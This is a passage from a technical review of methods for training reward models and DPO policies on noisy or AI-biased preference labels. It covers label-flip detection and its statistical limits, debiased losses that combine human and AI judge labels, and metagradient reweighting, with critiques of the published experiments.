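The second experiment used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, after 0 to 30% of the labels were flipped at random. A "clean" label here is therefore an unflipped AI label. A reward model compared each policy's responses with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The table gives win rates after two passes over the data. The two corrections based on a single flip rate used the true rate.

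| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Unbiased correction | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO kept their win rates as the flip rate rose, while ordinary DPO lost more than 15 points. RW-DPO flagged only about 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13% of the unflipped ones, so the steady win rates aren't evidence that both methods found and corrected the flips. Only 24% of RW-DPO's flags were correct at a 10% flip rate, rising to 40% at 20% and 50% at 30%. The share of labels it flagged rose only from 13% to 18% while the flip rate tripled, so that share is a poor estimate of how noisy a dataset is.

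Luo and colleagues reconstructed PLC-DPO's corrections from the final model and found that they fell almost equally on flipped and unflipped labels. Yet its win rates were as good. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something other than identifying flips. Both methods may help by reducing the influence of labels that conflict with the model, whether or not those labels are wrong.

RW-DPO also did not reverse any labels in this experiment, because no weight can fall below 0.54 with the chosen cut of 0.85 and saturation weight of 0.005. Luo and colleagues consider this a suitably cautious response to uncertain flags.

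RW-DPO's agreement with unflipped held-out labels was lower than ordinary DPO's at every flip rate. With 30% flips it was 61.2%, against 65.3% for ordinary DPO and 66.9% for label smoothing, which had the worst win rate. A trainer who judged reward models by agreement would therefore have rejected RW-DPO. The method also needs a model that has already learned a good deal. After a single pass through the data, the usual length of reward model training, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 46.2% with 10% flips to 31.6% with 30%. That was still better than ordinary DPO, which fell from 33.6% to 26.4%.

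In a wider test by Cho and colleagues, covering 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average. The unbiased correction came second with 55.5%, and ROPO averaged 46.7%. ROPO's results depended heavily on the data. On the fairly clean Nectar dataset it won only 26% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, but with 30% of the labels flipped it won 69%. ROPO discards a fixed share of the labels, which hurts performance when few of them are wrong.

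### What one label can reveal

Part of the trouble with the flags has nothing to do with the algorithm. Suppose a trainer knew the true gap d for a pair and wanted to decide from one label whether the source had flipped it. If flipped and unflipped labels were equally likely beforehand, the best rule would be to call a label flipped when it contradicts the true gap. This rule still fails whenever the honest preference would have gone against the gap, which happens with probability

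1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Luo and colleagues prove that no method can get below a minimum error, which is 12% at a gap of 2, 30% at a gap of 0.85 and 50% at a gap of zero. Therefore no model, however good, can sort close pairs this way.

Real flip rates are usually below one half, which changes the calculation. By Bayes' rule, a label that contradicts the true gap is a flip with these probabilities:

| True gap | If 10% of labels are flips | If 30% of labels are flips |
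| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.85 | 21% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% |
| 4 | 86% | 96% |

When 10% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts a gap of 2 is still more likely to be an honest minority view than an error. The trainer gets the lowest possible error rate on such pairs, 10%, by flagging nothing. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the gap exceeds log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Identifying every flip in a dataset of 20,000 comparisons would require a gap of around log 20,000, or 9.9, on every pair.

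The true gaps are unknown during training, which makes the task harder. *ROPO* gives an example in which 30% of labels are flipped and 60% of people agree on each pair. In this case, the DPO loss is guaranteed to be higher on a flipped label than on a correct one only if the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values.

Hard pairs can even mislead the detector. Cho and colleagues flipped some labels on such pairs and measured how often PLC-DPO gave a flipped label a higher flip score than an unflipped one. Random scores would do this 50% of the time. The rate was 29% when 5% of labels were flipped and 59% when 30% were, so at low flip rates the flipped labels tended to look more trustworthy than the rest. In a separate test with 20% of labels flipped, the rate was 73%.

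### Mixed human and AI labels

RW-DPO does not take a label's source as input. It compares each label with a gap that the model learned from all the labels, so it depends on most of them being right. If most labels come from AI and share a bias, the model should learn the bias first, and the human labels that contradict it will look like errors. This is an inference from the method's assumptions, since Luo and colleagues did not train on mixed sources.

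In the markdown example, pooling gives a gap of 1.99 in favour of the formatted response A, so the labels for B conflict with the model. These make up 30% of the human labels but only 10% of the AI labels, so RW-DPO flags human labels at three times the rate. With a cut of 1 and a spread of 1, each flagged label gets a weight of 0.73. At that weight, the training loss for these pairs has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap grows, so the next round would move the model further from the human gap of 0.85 than pooling did. On pairs where the judge's bias outweighs the human majority, RW-DPO could flag most of the human labels.

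The same mechanism would be useful if the judge were right and the annotators careless. The gap alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The closest test to biased AI labeling is the simulation that ties flips to a feature, so that the wrong labels share a cause. Even where these flips were a minority, they could pull the initial fit in the wrong direction. With 10% flips and skewed features, RW-DPO's estimate was about 14 degrees from the true direction, compared with 16 for the ordinary loss. With 40% flips, both were about 58 degrees off, and no other method did noticeably better. A fit to the correct labels was 9 degrees off.

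Random label errors can also bias the gap systematically. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human-labelled dialogue after swapping some of the labels at random. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap for a small model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one. The correlation between scores and response length increased with more swaps, rising from 0.16 to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped. A method that uses the gap to find wrong labels would then partly be checking whether the label favours the longer response.

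### Adding the source to the weight

*RE-PO* combines the model's gap with an estimated reliability η for each annotator. The probability that a label is correct becomes

w = ησ(d) / [ησ(d) + (1 − η)σ(−d)]

and each annotator's new η is the average w of their labels. This would let a trainer give human labels a high η at the start, but the updates can undo it. Suppose both sources start at 0.8 in the markdown example, with the pooled preference of 0.88. A label for A gets w = 0.97 and a label for B gets 0.35. The judge's average is then 0.91 and the human average is 0.78, so one update already rates the biased source as more reliable. The proof that *RE-PO* recovers true reliabilities assumes a model that already matches the true preferences.

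Weights can also come from agreement among annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives a comparison more weight when reliable annotators agree on it. Collecting several labels per pair can ease the detection limit, but two AI judges with the same bias can outvote one human.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested shared bias directly in *BA-DPO*. They added signatures to pairs of responses and simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured names typical of women. Ordinary DPO raised the probability that a small model signed with such a name from 0.50 to 0.96. With Group-DRO, which reweights groups of annotators, the probability was still 0.93, because reweighting can't remove a bias that every group has. Their method, which adds an offset to the gap when only one response has a feature the trainer has named, brought the probability down to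 0.55. With 227 real annotators, the offset removed about half of the extra length that DPO added to responses, while Group-DRO removed none.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that labels can identify differences in bias between annotators but not their average bias, because a preference that everyone shares cannot be distinguished from quality. For mixed data, a trainer could set the human offset to zero and estimate the judge's, which is 1.35 in the markdown example. The proof requires the two sources to have labelled some of the same pairs, including pairs in which only one response has the feature.

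## Correcting AI labels with pairs that both sources have labelled

The offset that Ferrara and colleagues add to the reward gap removes a bias only if the trainer has identified the feature that causes it. A debiased loss doesn't require the trainer to identify that feature. It uses pairs labelled by both humans and the AI judge to measure how the judge's errors change the loss, then subtracts that change. These pairs cost little extra once a trainer has human labels, because AI labels are cheap.

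Suppose an AI judge has labelled all M pairs in a dataset, and people have also labelled n of them. For each pair, d is the reward gap, q is the judge's target, and z is the human label (1 if the person preferred the first response, 0 otherwise). Write ℓ(t, d) for the usual loss with target t, −t log σ(d) − (1 − t) log σ(−d). The debiased loss is

L = average of ℓ(q, d) over all M pairs + average of [ℓ(z, d) − ℓ(q, d)] over the n doubly labelled pairs

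The first average is the loss from training on AI labels alone. The second estimates how much that loss would change if human labels replaced the AI labels.

In the markdown example, the judge prefers the formatted response A in 90% of pairs and people prefer it in 70%. In the doubly labelled pairs, the human rate is 0.20 lower than the judge's, so the fitted preference is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, which matches the human rate. Pooling gave 0.88. On other kinds of pairs, where the judge and people agree on average, the correction averages zero. The correction therefore fixes the model's preference on markdown pairs without shifting it on the others, provided the model can distinguish the two kinds.

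The loss is unbiased if the n pairs are a random sample of the M. The average of ℓ(q, d) over the sample then has the same expected value as the average over all pairs. The two averages enter the loss with opposite signs, so they cancel in expectation. This leaves the expected value of ℓ(z, d), which is the loss that human labels on every pair would have given. The result holds however accurate the judge is, even if it guesses or is always wrong.

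### Origins and requirements

This construction has several names in statistics. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, uses it to estimate averages and regression coefficients from a few real measurements and many machine predictions. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) extended the method to a wide class of losses. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that the version for averages matches an older estimator from survey sampling and is a special case of a doubly robust method from research on missing data.

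A doubly robust estimator gives the right answer in large samples if either the model that fills in missing labels or the model of which items received labels is correct. A trainer who picks pairs for human labelling at random knows the second model exactly, so the estimator works even if the AI judge, which fills in the missing labels, is wrong. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to RLHF, but with the preference model and the reference policy as the two components.

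The human sample has to be representative of the full dataset. If people label only the hardest pairs, the trainer will measure the judge's errors on hard pairs and then apply the correction to easy ones. Density-ratio weights can fix this by weighting each doubly labelled pair by how common such pairs are in the full dataset, divided by how common they are in the human sample.

When responses come from two different language models, the weight is a product of probability ratios over every token and can become extreme. If one model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the other does, the ratio for that response is about 17,000. Drawing the human sample at random from the same pool avoids the problem.

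The judge must also be independent of the human labels. A judge trained on those labels will tend to reproduce them, so the correction shrinks towards zero even though the judge still makes errors on the other pairs.

### Targets above 1 and below 0

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, rewrite the debiased loss as an ordinary loss with unusual targets. The cross-entropy is linear in its target, since ℓ(t, d) = log(1 + e^d) − t·d. The terms for each pair therefore combine into one. A pair with only an AI label keeps the target q, and a doubly labelled pair gets the target

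q + (M/n)(z − q)

With 1,000 human labels among 5,000 pairs, M/n is 5. If the judge gives the first response a probability of 0.8 and the person prefers it too, the target is 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8. If the person prefers the second response, the target is 0.8 − 5 × 0.8 = −3.2.

Neither number is a probability, but the average target over all the data is correct. Suppose people prefer the first response in 70% of such pairs. The doubly labelled pairs then have an average target of 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × (−3.2) = 0.30. They make up a fifth of the data and the other targets are all 0.8, so the overall average is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70.

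A small batch of training pairs may be far from this average. A batch of 32 contains about two pairs with a target of −3.2, and one more or fewer shifts the batch's average target by about 0.13. Each of these pairs also pushes the gap down with a strength of σ(d) + 3.2, however low the gap already is, while an ordinary label's push never exceeds 1.

A network that can fit each pair separately would drive the gap for such a pair towards minus infinity, as with the unbiased flip-rate correction. Pham and colleagues' convergence theorem avoids this case by assuming the gaps stay within fixed bounds.

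Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, found that training image models with the same loss was unstable, so they multiplied the correction by a factor that rises from near 0 to 1 during training. For detecting objects in driving scenes, they applied the correction only in the last pass. With human labels on a sixteenth of the data, average precision was 11.2 for human labels alone, 11.6 for pooling and 12.3 for the debiased loss. With a quarter labelled, pooling scored highest, at 28.4, compared with 27.5 for the debiased loss and 25.7 for human labels alone. Their judge was a model trained on the same human labels, which violates the independence requirement and may have weakened the correction.

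### When the AI labels help

A loss that uses AI labels can be unbiased and still do worse than one that uses only the human labels. In the markdown example, suppose 10,000 pairs have AI labels, 1,000 of them also have human labels, and the two labels are independent within the group. The debiased estimate of the human preference rate then has a standard error of 0.0171, compared with 0.0145 for the 1,000 human labels alone. The AI labels only add noise here because they don't help predict whether a person will choose B on a given pair.

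Angelopoulos and colleagues reduce this cost with a tuning weight λ, which multiplies everything that involves AI labels:

average of ℓ(z, d) over the human-labelled pairs + λ · [average of ℓ(q, d) over the other pairs − average of ℓ(q, d) over the human-labelled pairs]

Setting λ = 0 trains on human labels alone, and setting λ = 1 applies the full correction. The loss is unbiased for every λ. For estimating an average, the best λ is Cov(z, q) / [(1 + r)Var(q)], where r is the number of human-labelled pairs divided by the number of other pairs.

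The simplest case shows how good a judge has to be. Suppose the trainer wants to estimate a single preference rate, both sources favour the first response half the time, and AI labels are unlimited. The debiased estimate is then as precise as one from this many human labels:

| Judge's agreement with human labels | 1,000 human labels count as, with λ = 1 | Best λ | 1,000 human labels count as, with the best λ |
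| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 625 | 0.2 | 1,042 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,333 |
| 80% | 1,250 | 0.6 | 1,563 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.8 | 2,778 |

With λ = 1, a judge that agrees with people less than 75% of the time makes the estimate worse. Many judges in the studies above fall below 75%. For example, Gemini's labels matched 68% of the human labels in Driss and colleagues' data.

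In theory, the best λ never makes the estimate worse, but the trainer has to estimate λ from the same human labels. Mani and colleagues found that, for normally distributed data, tuning λ helps only if the correlation between the two kinds of label exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That threshold is 0.03 with 1,000 human labels, which is easy to exceed, but 0.2 with 27. Tuning one λ for a whole dataset is therefore safe, but tuning a separate λ for each rare kind of pair may not be.

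The large-sample theory is less encouraging for reward models, which estimate many preference rates at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a lower bound on the variance of any estimator that uses both kinds of data without assumptions about the judge. If the model can represent human preferences exactly, this bound equals the variance from human labels alone. At the correct parameters, the only remaining error in the gradient comes from people disagreeing about the same pair, and a judge given only the responses can't predict which person will label it. Even a judge that gave the exact human preference rate for every pair would not lower the variance, because the debiased loss compares its output with individual human labels and so includes their noise.

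Real reward models have far more parameters than labels and fit preferences imperfectly, so a benefit is still possible in practice despite this limit, but experiments have to establish it.

### DDPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to DPO in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* and call the result Debiased DPO (DDPO). The loss is the average DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs, plus the average difference between the human-label and AI-label losses on the pairs with both labels, where each difference is weighted by a density ratio. It uses λ = 1. Like other DPO losses, it can be adapted to train reward models.

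They prove that the expected reward of the resulting policy falls short of the best policy's by at most the order of

(1/βε) · [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · ‖ŵ − w‖ ]

Here N is the number of AI-labelled pairs, n is the number of pairs that both sources labelled, v measures the complexity of the policy class, and ν is the rate at which the two sources disagree. β is the strength of DPO's penalty, and ε is a lower limit on the density ratios and on the reference model's probabilities.

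The first term is sampling error from the AI labels. The second is the error in measuring the judge's bias, and it falls with more human labels or a better judge. The third comes from errors in the estimated density ratios ŵ, and it disappears if both sets of responses have the same origin or the trainer knows the true ratios w. Because ε is tiny for long responses, the bound is useful for showing how the error depends on these factors, but not for estimating its size.

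Ignoring constants, the second term exceeds the first until n reaches νN. With 100,000 AI labels and a disagreement rate of 0.3, that takes 30,000 human labels. A better judge can lower ν but not to zero, because people also disagree with one another.

For most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated AI labels by randomly flipping 40% of the true labels in a dataset. They then gave a random 20% of pairs both the true label and the simulated AI label. The table gives win rates against the starting policy for film reviews with positive sentiment, and against reference responses for the other tasks. In the last row, the AI labels come from a weak judge, Qwen3-1.7B, instead of random flips. The judge agreed with the "true" labels 62% of the time.

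| Task | Starting policy | Pooling | DDPO | All true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The policies generated the summaries and dialogue at a low temperature, which makes the text less random. At a higher temperature, DDPO did slightly better on summaries than the policy trained on all true labels (63.9% against 62.1%) and matched it on dialogue with random flips.

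### The missing baseline

Xia and colleagues show that DDPO beats pooling, but they do not compare DDPO with a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels, so it is unclear whether the AI labels contributed anything.

There are good reasons to doubt that they did. A judge with a 40% flip rate agrees with the true labels 60% of the time, well below the 75% needed at λ = 1. With four such AI labels per true label, the debiased estimate of a single rate has between 1.5 and 1.9 times the variance of an estimate from the true labels alone, depending on whether the first average includes the doubly labelled pairs. The flipped labels also hold little information. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, each is worth at most 4% of a true label, so four of them add at most 16%.

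Yet DDPO performed nearly as well as a policy trained on five times as many true labels. The most likely explanation is that a fifth of the true labels was nearly enough for these tasks. A fair test would train a policy on that fifth alone for as many steps as DDPO, since one pass over a fifth of the data gives only a fifth as many updates.

The random flips also made pooling easy to beat. If each pair counts once, 32% of the pooled labels are wrong, which shrinks the reward gaps but leaves the better response ahead. A trainer could restore much of the lost effect with a smaller β or a flip-rate correction, but Xia and colleagues kept the default settings and tested neither. Only the weak-judge experiment includes systematic bias, which is harder to correct.

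GPT-4o mini made the true labels for the film reviews, and Qwen3-30B made them in the weak-judge experiment, where it also graded the final responses. The summary and dialogue experiments with random flips used human labels.

Xia and colleagues' second method, DIPO, applies the correction to identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO directly maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference model's, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. In DIPO, the judge estimates this probability on fresh responses, and the human labels correct the estimate. The two main sources of error, the judge and the density ratios, appear in DIPO's error bound mainly as a product, so that part of the bound is small if either one is accurate.

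On film reviews, DIPO won 87.4% of comparisons, against 79.9% for pooling and 96.4% for all true labels. A variant that gives the human labels extra weight beat plain DIPO in every test, by up to 8 points. This would be consistent with DIPO's performance coming mostly from the human labels. But the variant also adds a second estimate of the same probability to the objective. This makes the penalty for drifting from the reference model relatively weaker, which may explain part of the gain.

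### DeDPO: a real judge and a human-only baseline

Pham and colleagues made the missing comparison in experiments with image generators. They took 5,000 pairs of images with human labels, kept the labels for a random 1,250 and had an AI judge, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, label the other 3,750. They then trained two image generators, SD1.5 and the larger SDXL, on pairs from each of two datasets, FiFA and HPDv2. The table gives the generated images' average PickScore, a score assigned by a model trained on human preferences. In the last row, the judge is CLIP, an older model that matches images to text.

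| Training labels and loss | FiFA, SD1.5 | FiFA, SDXL | HPDv2, SD1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 Qwen, pooled | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 Qwen, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 CLIP, DeDPO | 21.90 | 22.57 | 21.60 | 22.44 |

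With Qwen as the judge, DeDPO beat the human-only baseline in all four columns and pooling in three, and it roughly matched training on 5,000 human labels. The HPDv2 results are weak evidence, because quadrupling the human labels made almost no difference there. The best evidence is SDXL on FiFA, where DeDPO closed nearly all of the 0.27 gap between 1,250 and 5,000 human labels, while pooling closed only 0.04 of it.

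The differences are small, but the standard deviation of DeDPO's PickScore across 15 test runs with different random seeds was below 0.01. If those runs only generated new images from the same trained model, that figure doesn't include variation between training runs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash compared SDXL images for 200 prompts, it chose DeDPO over pooling 76 to 78% of the time for general quality and visual appeal. It also chose DeDPO over training on 5,000 human labels, by about 57% to 27–31% with the remainder tied, although the PickScores were practically equal.

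CLIP is a useful control because its labels matched human ones only about half the time, no better than guessing. A debiased loss can't gain information from such labels, and in three columns DeDPO with CLIP scored the same as the human-only baseline or slightly lower. But with SD1.5 on FiFA, it scored 21.90, almost as high as with Qwen. DeDPO's gain in that column probably comes from something other than the content of the AI labels, such as how the loss changes the course of training. With SDXL on FiFA, Qwen helped and CLIP didn't, so the content of the labels does seem to matter there.

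Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. At that level of agreement, the variance formula for estimating a single preference rate predicts that 1,250 human labels with DeDPO are as useful as about 1,470 human labels alone, far fewer than the 5,000 they matched. Either AI labels help large networks in ways that the formula doesn't account for, or PickScore stops rising long before 5,000 labels.

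The formula is better at predicting the effect of more AI labels. It predicts that going from 3,750 AI labels to an unlimited number would lower the variance by only about 6%, because the number of human labels limits how far the variance can fall. In Pham and colleagues' test with about 1,200 human labels and SD1.5, DeDPO's PickScore stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 as the number of AI labels rose from 3,800 to 98,800. Pooling peaked at 21.82 with 8,800 AI labels and then fell to 21.69, as one would expect when a biased source dominates the average.

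Pham and colleagues also replaced Qwen's labels with human labels, 20% of them flipped at random to match Qwen's error rate. With SD1.5 on FiFA, DeDPO's score dropped from 21.91 to 21.72, just below the 21.76 from 1,250 human labels alone, and pooling's score dropped to 21.49. Random flips are therefore a poor substitute for a real judge with the same error rate. Xia and colleagues flipped twice as many labels, so their DDPO policies might also have done worse than a human-only baseline.

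## Learning the weights from a small trusted set

A debiased loss needs both human and AI labels on a random sample of the training pairs. Many trainers instead have something like a few thousand good comparisons on the prompts they care about most. Driss and colleagues (October 2026) use a trusted set of this kind to choose a weight for every training pair. Their method raises a pair's weight if counting it more would make the trained reward model better at predicting the trusted labels, and lowers it if counting it more would make the model worse. They tested the method on several datasets, including one that mixes human labels with labels from Gemini 3 Flash.

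### Two nested problems

For any set of weights w, training on the weighted Bradley–Terry loss, Σ wᵢ · [−log σ(dᵢ)], produces a reward model with parameters θ(w). Its loss on the trusted set, L′(θ(w)), is the average of −log σ(d) over the trusted pairs. The aim is to find the weights that minimize L′. The reward model never trains on the trusted labels, so they influence it only through the weights.

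Example weights can correct a judge's bias, which a single source weight can't do. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, give a formula that shows why. If the labels on some kind of pair favour A at a rate q, labels for A have weight w_A and labels for B have weight w_B, then the best-fitting reward gap is

d = log(q / (1 − q)) + log(w_A / w_B)

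A source weight multiplies w_A and w_B by the same number, so it leaves the gap for that source's labels unchanged. In the markdown example, the judge's 90% preference for A gives a gap of 2.20, and the human gap is 0.85. To match it, the second term has to be −1.35, so a label for A should count 0.26 times as much as a label for B. The judge's 8,100 labels for A then have a total weight of 2,100, against 900 for B, and the fitted preference is 70%.

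Qu and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, the weights that minimise the trusted loss recover, for every pair, the gap that clean labels would have given. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give each pair any gap, and a clean trusted set that could have included any of the training pairs. They note that such a set may not be available, and their own method does not use one.

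Example weights that are flexible enough to correct a bias can also fit chance patterns in the trusted set. Suppose that only 20 trusted pairs have the markdown difference and that people happened to choose A in 17 of them. The weights that minimize the trusted loss then set the preference for A to 85%, even with 9,000 AI labels. In the mixed-label experiment, Driss and colleagues had about 155,000 weights and 3,000 trusted pairs, so they had to stop before the weights fitted the trusted set too closely.

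### The gradient through training

Testing each weight separately would take one training run per weight, but a gradient gives the effect of all of them at once. The simplest version looks at a single training step. With learning rate η, a pair whose loss has the gradient gᵢ moves the parameters by −ηwᵢgᵢ, so

∂L′/∂wᵢ = −η · ∇L′ · gᵢ

The pair gains weight if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the trusted set's gradient.

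This rule accounts only for a label's immediate effect. In the markdown example, the reward gap starts at 0, below the human gap of 0.85. At first, every label for A moves the gap in the right direction, so the rule gives more weight to the labels that the judge produces too often. It lowers their weight only once the gap has passed 0.85. A gradient through the whole training run accounts for the final gap, which is 1.99 with pooling, and lowers the weight of those labels from the start.

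For plain gradient descent, the effect of a pair used at step t passes through every later step until training ends with the parameters θ_T:

∂L′/∂wᵢ = −η · ∇L′(θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{t+1}) gᵢ

Here H_s is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at step s. Each factor shows how a later step shrinks or redirects the change that the pair made. For a model with 500 million parameters, this matrix is too large to write out, but the calculation doesn't require writing it out. The program starts with ∇L′(θ_T) and works backwards through the training steps. It keeps one vector of 500 million numbers and uses it at each step to compute the derivative for the pairs in that step. Driss and colleagues call these derivatives metagradients. Their formula has extra terms because they train with the AdamW optimizer.

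The backward calculation needs the model's parameters at every step, which the program must either store or compute again. To limit the cost, they divide each pass over the data into segments, typically 5 to 10% of training. For each segment, the procedure is:

1. Train the reward model on the segment's pairs with their current weights.
2. Measure the loss on the trusted set.
3. Compute the metagradient back to the start of the segment.
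4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the trusted loss.

After each pass, the reward model returns to its starting parameters, but the weights keep their new values. Most experiments used between 5 and 15 passes. In some, each update used only the sign of the metagradient and changed a weight by 0.1, so ten passes could move a weight by at most 1. In the markdown example, six such updates would lower the weight of labels for A from 1 to 0.4 and raise the weight of labels for B from 1 to 1.6. The ratio of these weights is 0.25, close to the 0.26 that removes the bias.

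A segment still leaves out what happens later in training, but with 155,000 pairs in batches of 128, it covers about 60 to 120 steps, compared with one for the one-step rule.

### A rule that gives weights to unseen pairs

A separate weight for each pair is no use for pairs that arrive later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learned a linear rule that computes the weight from the text:

w = log(1 + e^(a·φ + b))

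An embedding model from OpenAI turns the prompt and the two responses into 1,536 numbers each, and φ is the combined list of 4,608. Training adjusts only a and b, which together contain 4,609 numbers regardless of dataset size. The outer function keeps every weight positive. In tests with 45,000 human-labelled pairs and up to 2,000 pairs from the target domain, the rule's test loss was comparable to that of separate weights.

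The rule can correct a bias like the one in the markdown example only if φ encodes which response was preferred, for instance because the preferred response always comes first. It also gives a human label and an AI label for the same response the same weight, because φ doesn't include the label's source. A trainer could add the source as another input, but the mixed-label experiment used separate weights and didn't test this.

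### The mixture of human and Gemini labels

Driss and colleagues started with 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people compare responses from two language models. They had Gemini 3 Flash label the same pairs, and it agreed with the user 68% of the time. The judging prompt listed depth and detail among its criteria, which may have favoured long responses. They then drew 45,000 pairs with their human labels and 110,000 different pairs with their Gemini labels, to imitate a trainer who can get AI labels cheaply.

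The trusted set contained 3,000 Arena comparisons on expert prompts, which Arena had filtered for sophisticated questions from specialised fields. Another 547 such comparisons served as the test set. The trusted set is therefore closer to the test set than the training data is, but its labels are still votes by Arena users and aren't necessarily more accurate.

The reward models had 0.5 billion parameters. Without learned weights, the 45,000 human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, and the Gemini labels alone gave a poor one. Pooling the two sets did better than the Gemini labels alone but no better than the human labels alone. With learned weights, the Gemini labels alone came much closer to the human labels alone, and the mixture gave the lowest loss of all. Driss and colleagues describe this order in the text but show the losses only in a graph.

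Comparing the weighted models with the unweighted ones gives the weighted models an advantage, because their weights were learned from 3,000 additional human labels on the right kind of prompt. Comparing the weighted models with each other is fairer, since they all used the same trusted set. This second comparison supports the claim that adding 110,000 AI labels to 45,000 human ones can help.

The Gemini labels may have helped in two ways, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The learned weights may have reduced the influence of Gemini's mistakes. They may also have favoured pairs that resemble the expert test, and the mixture contained many more of those than the human-labelled data alone. Arena classifies about 5.5% of its comparisons as expert. At that rate, the human-labelled pairs would include about 2,500 expert prompts and the Gemini-labelled pairs another 6,000. A useful control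 would give all Gemini labels a single weight, tuned on the same trusted set. If this worked nearly as well, the trainer could use that one weight instead of learning 155,000.

A second experiment used 77,000 human labels and 77,000 Gemini labels on different pairs, so the number of labels could not explain a difference between the sources. An appendix includes its loss curves but no discussion of which set did best, so the evidence for the mixture comes from the experiment with sets of unequal size.

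The test set is also small, at 547 pairs. If the difference in loss between two models has a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs, which seems plausible for models of this kind, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.009. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 could then be due to chance.

The weights did overfit to the trusted set in some runs. With all 155,577 human labels, the first few weight updates lowered the loss on the expert test, but further updates lowered only the loss on the trusted set. Driss and colleagues saw the same pattern in two of the experiments with bot labels, and they suspect some overfitting in a run with Gemini labels. They chose when to stop by measuring the loss on a separate set of 100 pairs. The same assumption gives a standard error of 0.02 for that set.

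They did not train a policy with any of these reward models, so the results show only that the models better predict Arena votes, which would reflect any preference voters have for length or formatting.

Some of the researchers have an interest in the outcome. Andrew Ilyas co-founded Hiddenweights, which develops automated ways to build training data and rewards, and Hedi Driss and Yejin Huh work there. Anastasios Angelopoulos, one of the researchers behind PPI++, co-founded Arena, which supplied the comparisons. Others could repeat much of the work using the public Arena datasets, and for now independent replication would add more than another experiment by the same group.

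### Bot labels and a specialised domain

A test with known bad labels gives more direct evidence that learned weights can reduce their influence. Arena had flagged 10,000 comparisons as made by bots or by users trying to manipulate its rankings. Driss and colleagues added these to between 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary human comparisons, again with expert prompts as the target. The flagged labels could raise the test loss of an unweighted model, especially when there were few ordinary labels. Learned weights restored performance in almost every case, and the weights of the flagged labels gradually fell during training, although the method had no information about which labels were flagged.

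Bot votes are probably easier to pick out than unreliable AI labels. An AI judge that agrees with people on 68% of pairs is usually right, and its errors may fall mostly on pairs where its label looks reasonable.

The largest reported gain came from a change of domain, to comparisons in science, mathematics and coding (STEM) labelled by annotators with relevant expertise or by the correctness of a mathematical solution. A reward model trained on all 155,577 Arena comparisons had a test loss of 0.6631, little better than the 0.693 of a model that gives all responses the same score. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.5572, which means that the geometric mean probability the model gave to the preferred response rose from 0.515 to 0.573. The STEM test set has 6,796 pairs, so chance is a much less likely explanation than for the expert results.

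Driss and colleagues also compared their weights with three methods that score each training pair by its estimated influence on the target and keep only the highest-scoring pairs. Learned weights gave the lowest STEM loss in all four training sets, beating the best competitor by 0.025 to 0.041. Keeping only a few pairs sometimes performed very badly. When the method TracIn kept 10% of the Arena comparisons, the test loss rose to 1.739. People had preferred the shorter response in 80.6% of the comparisons it kept, compared with 40.3% in the full set. This skew may have caused the high loss, but the researchers say they did not establish this.

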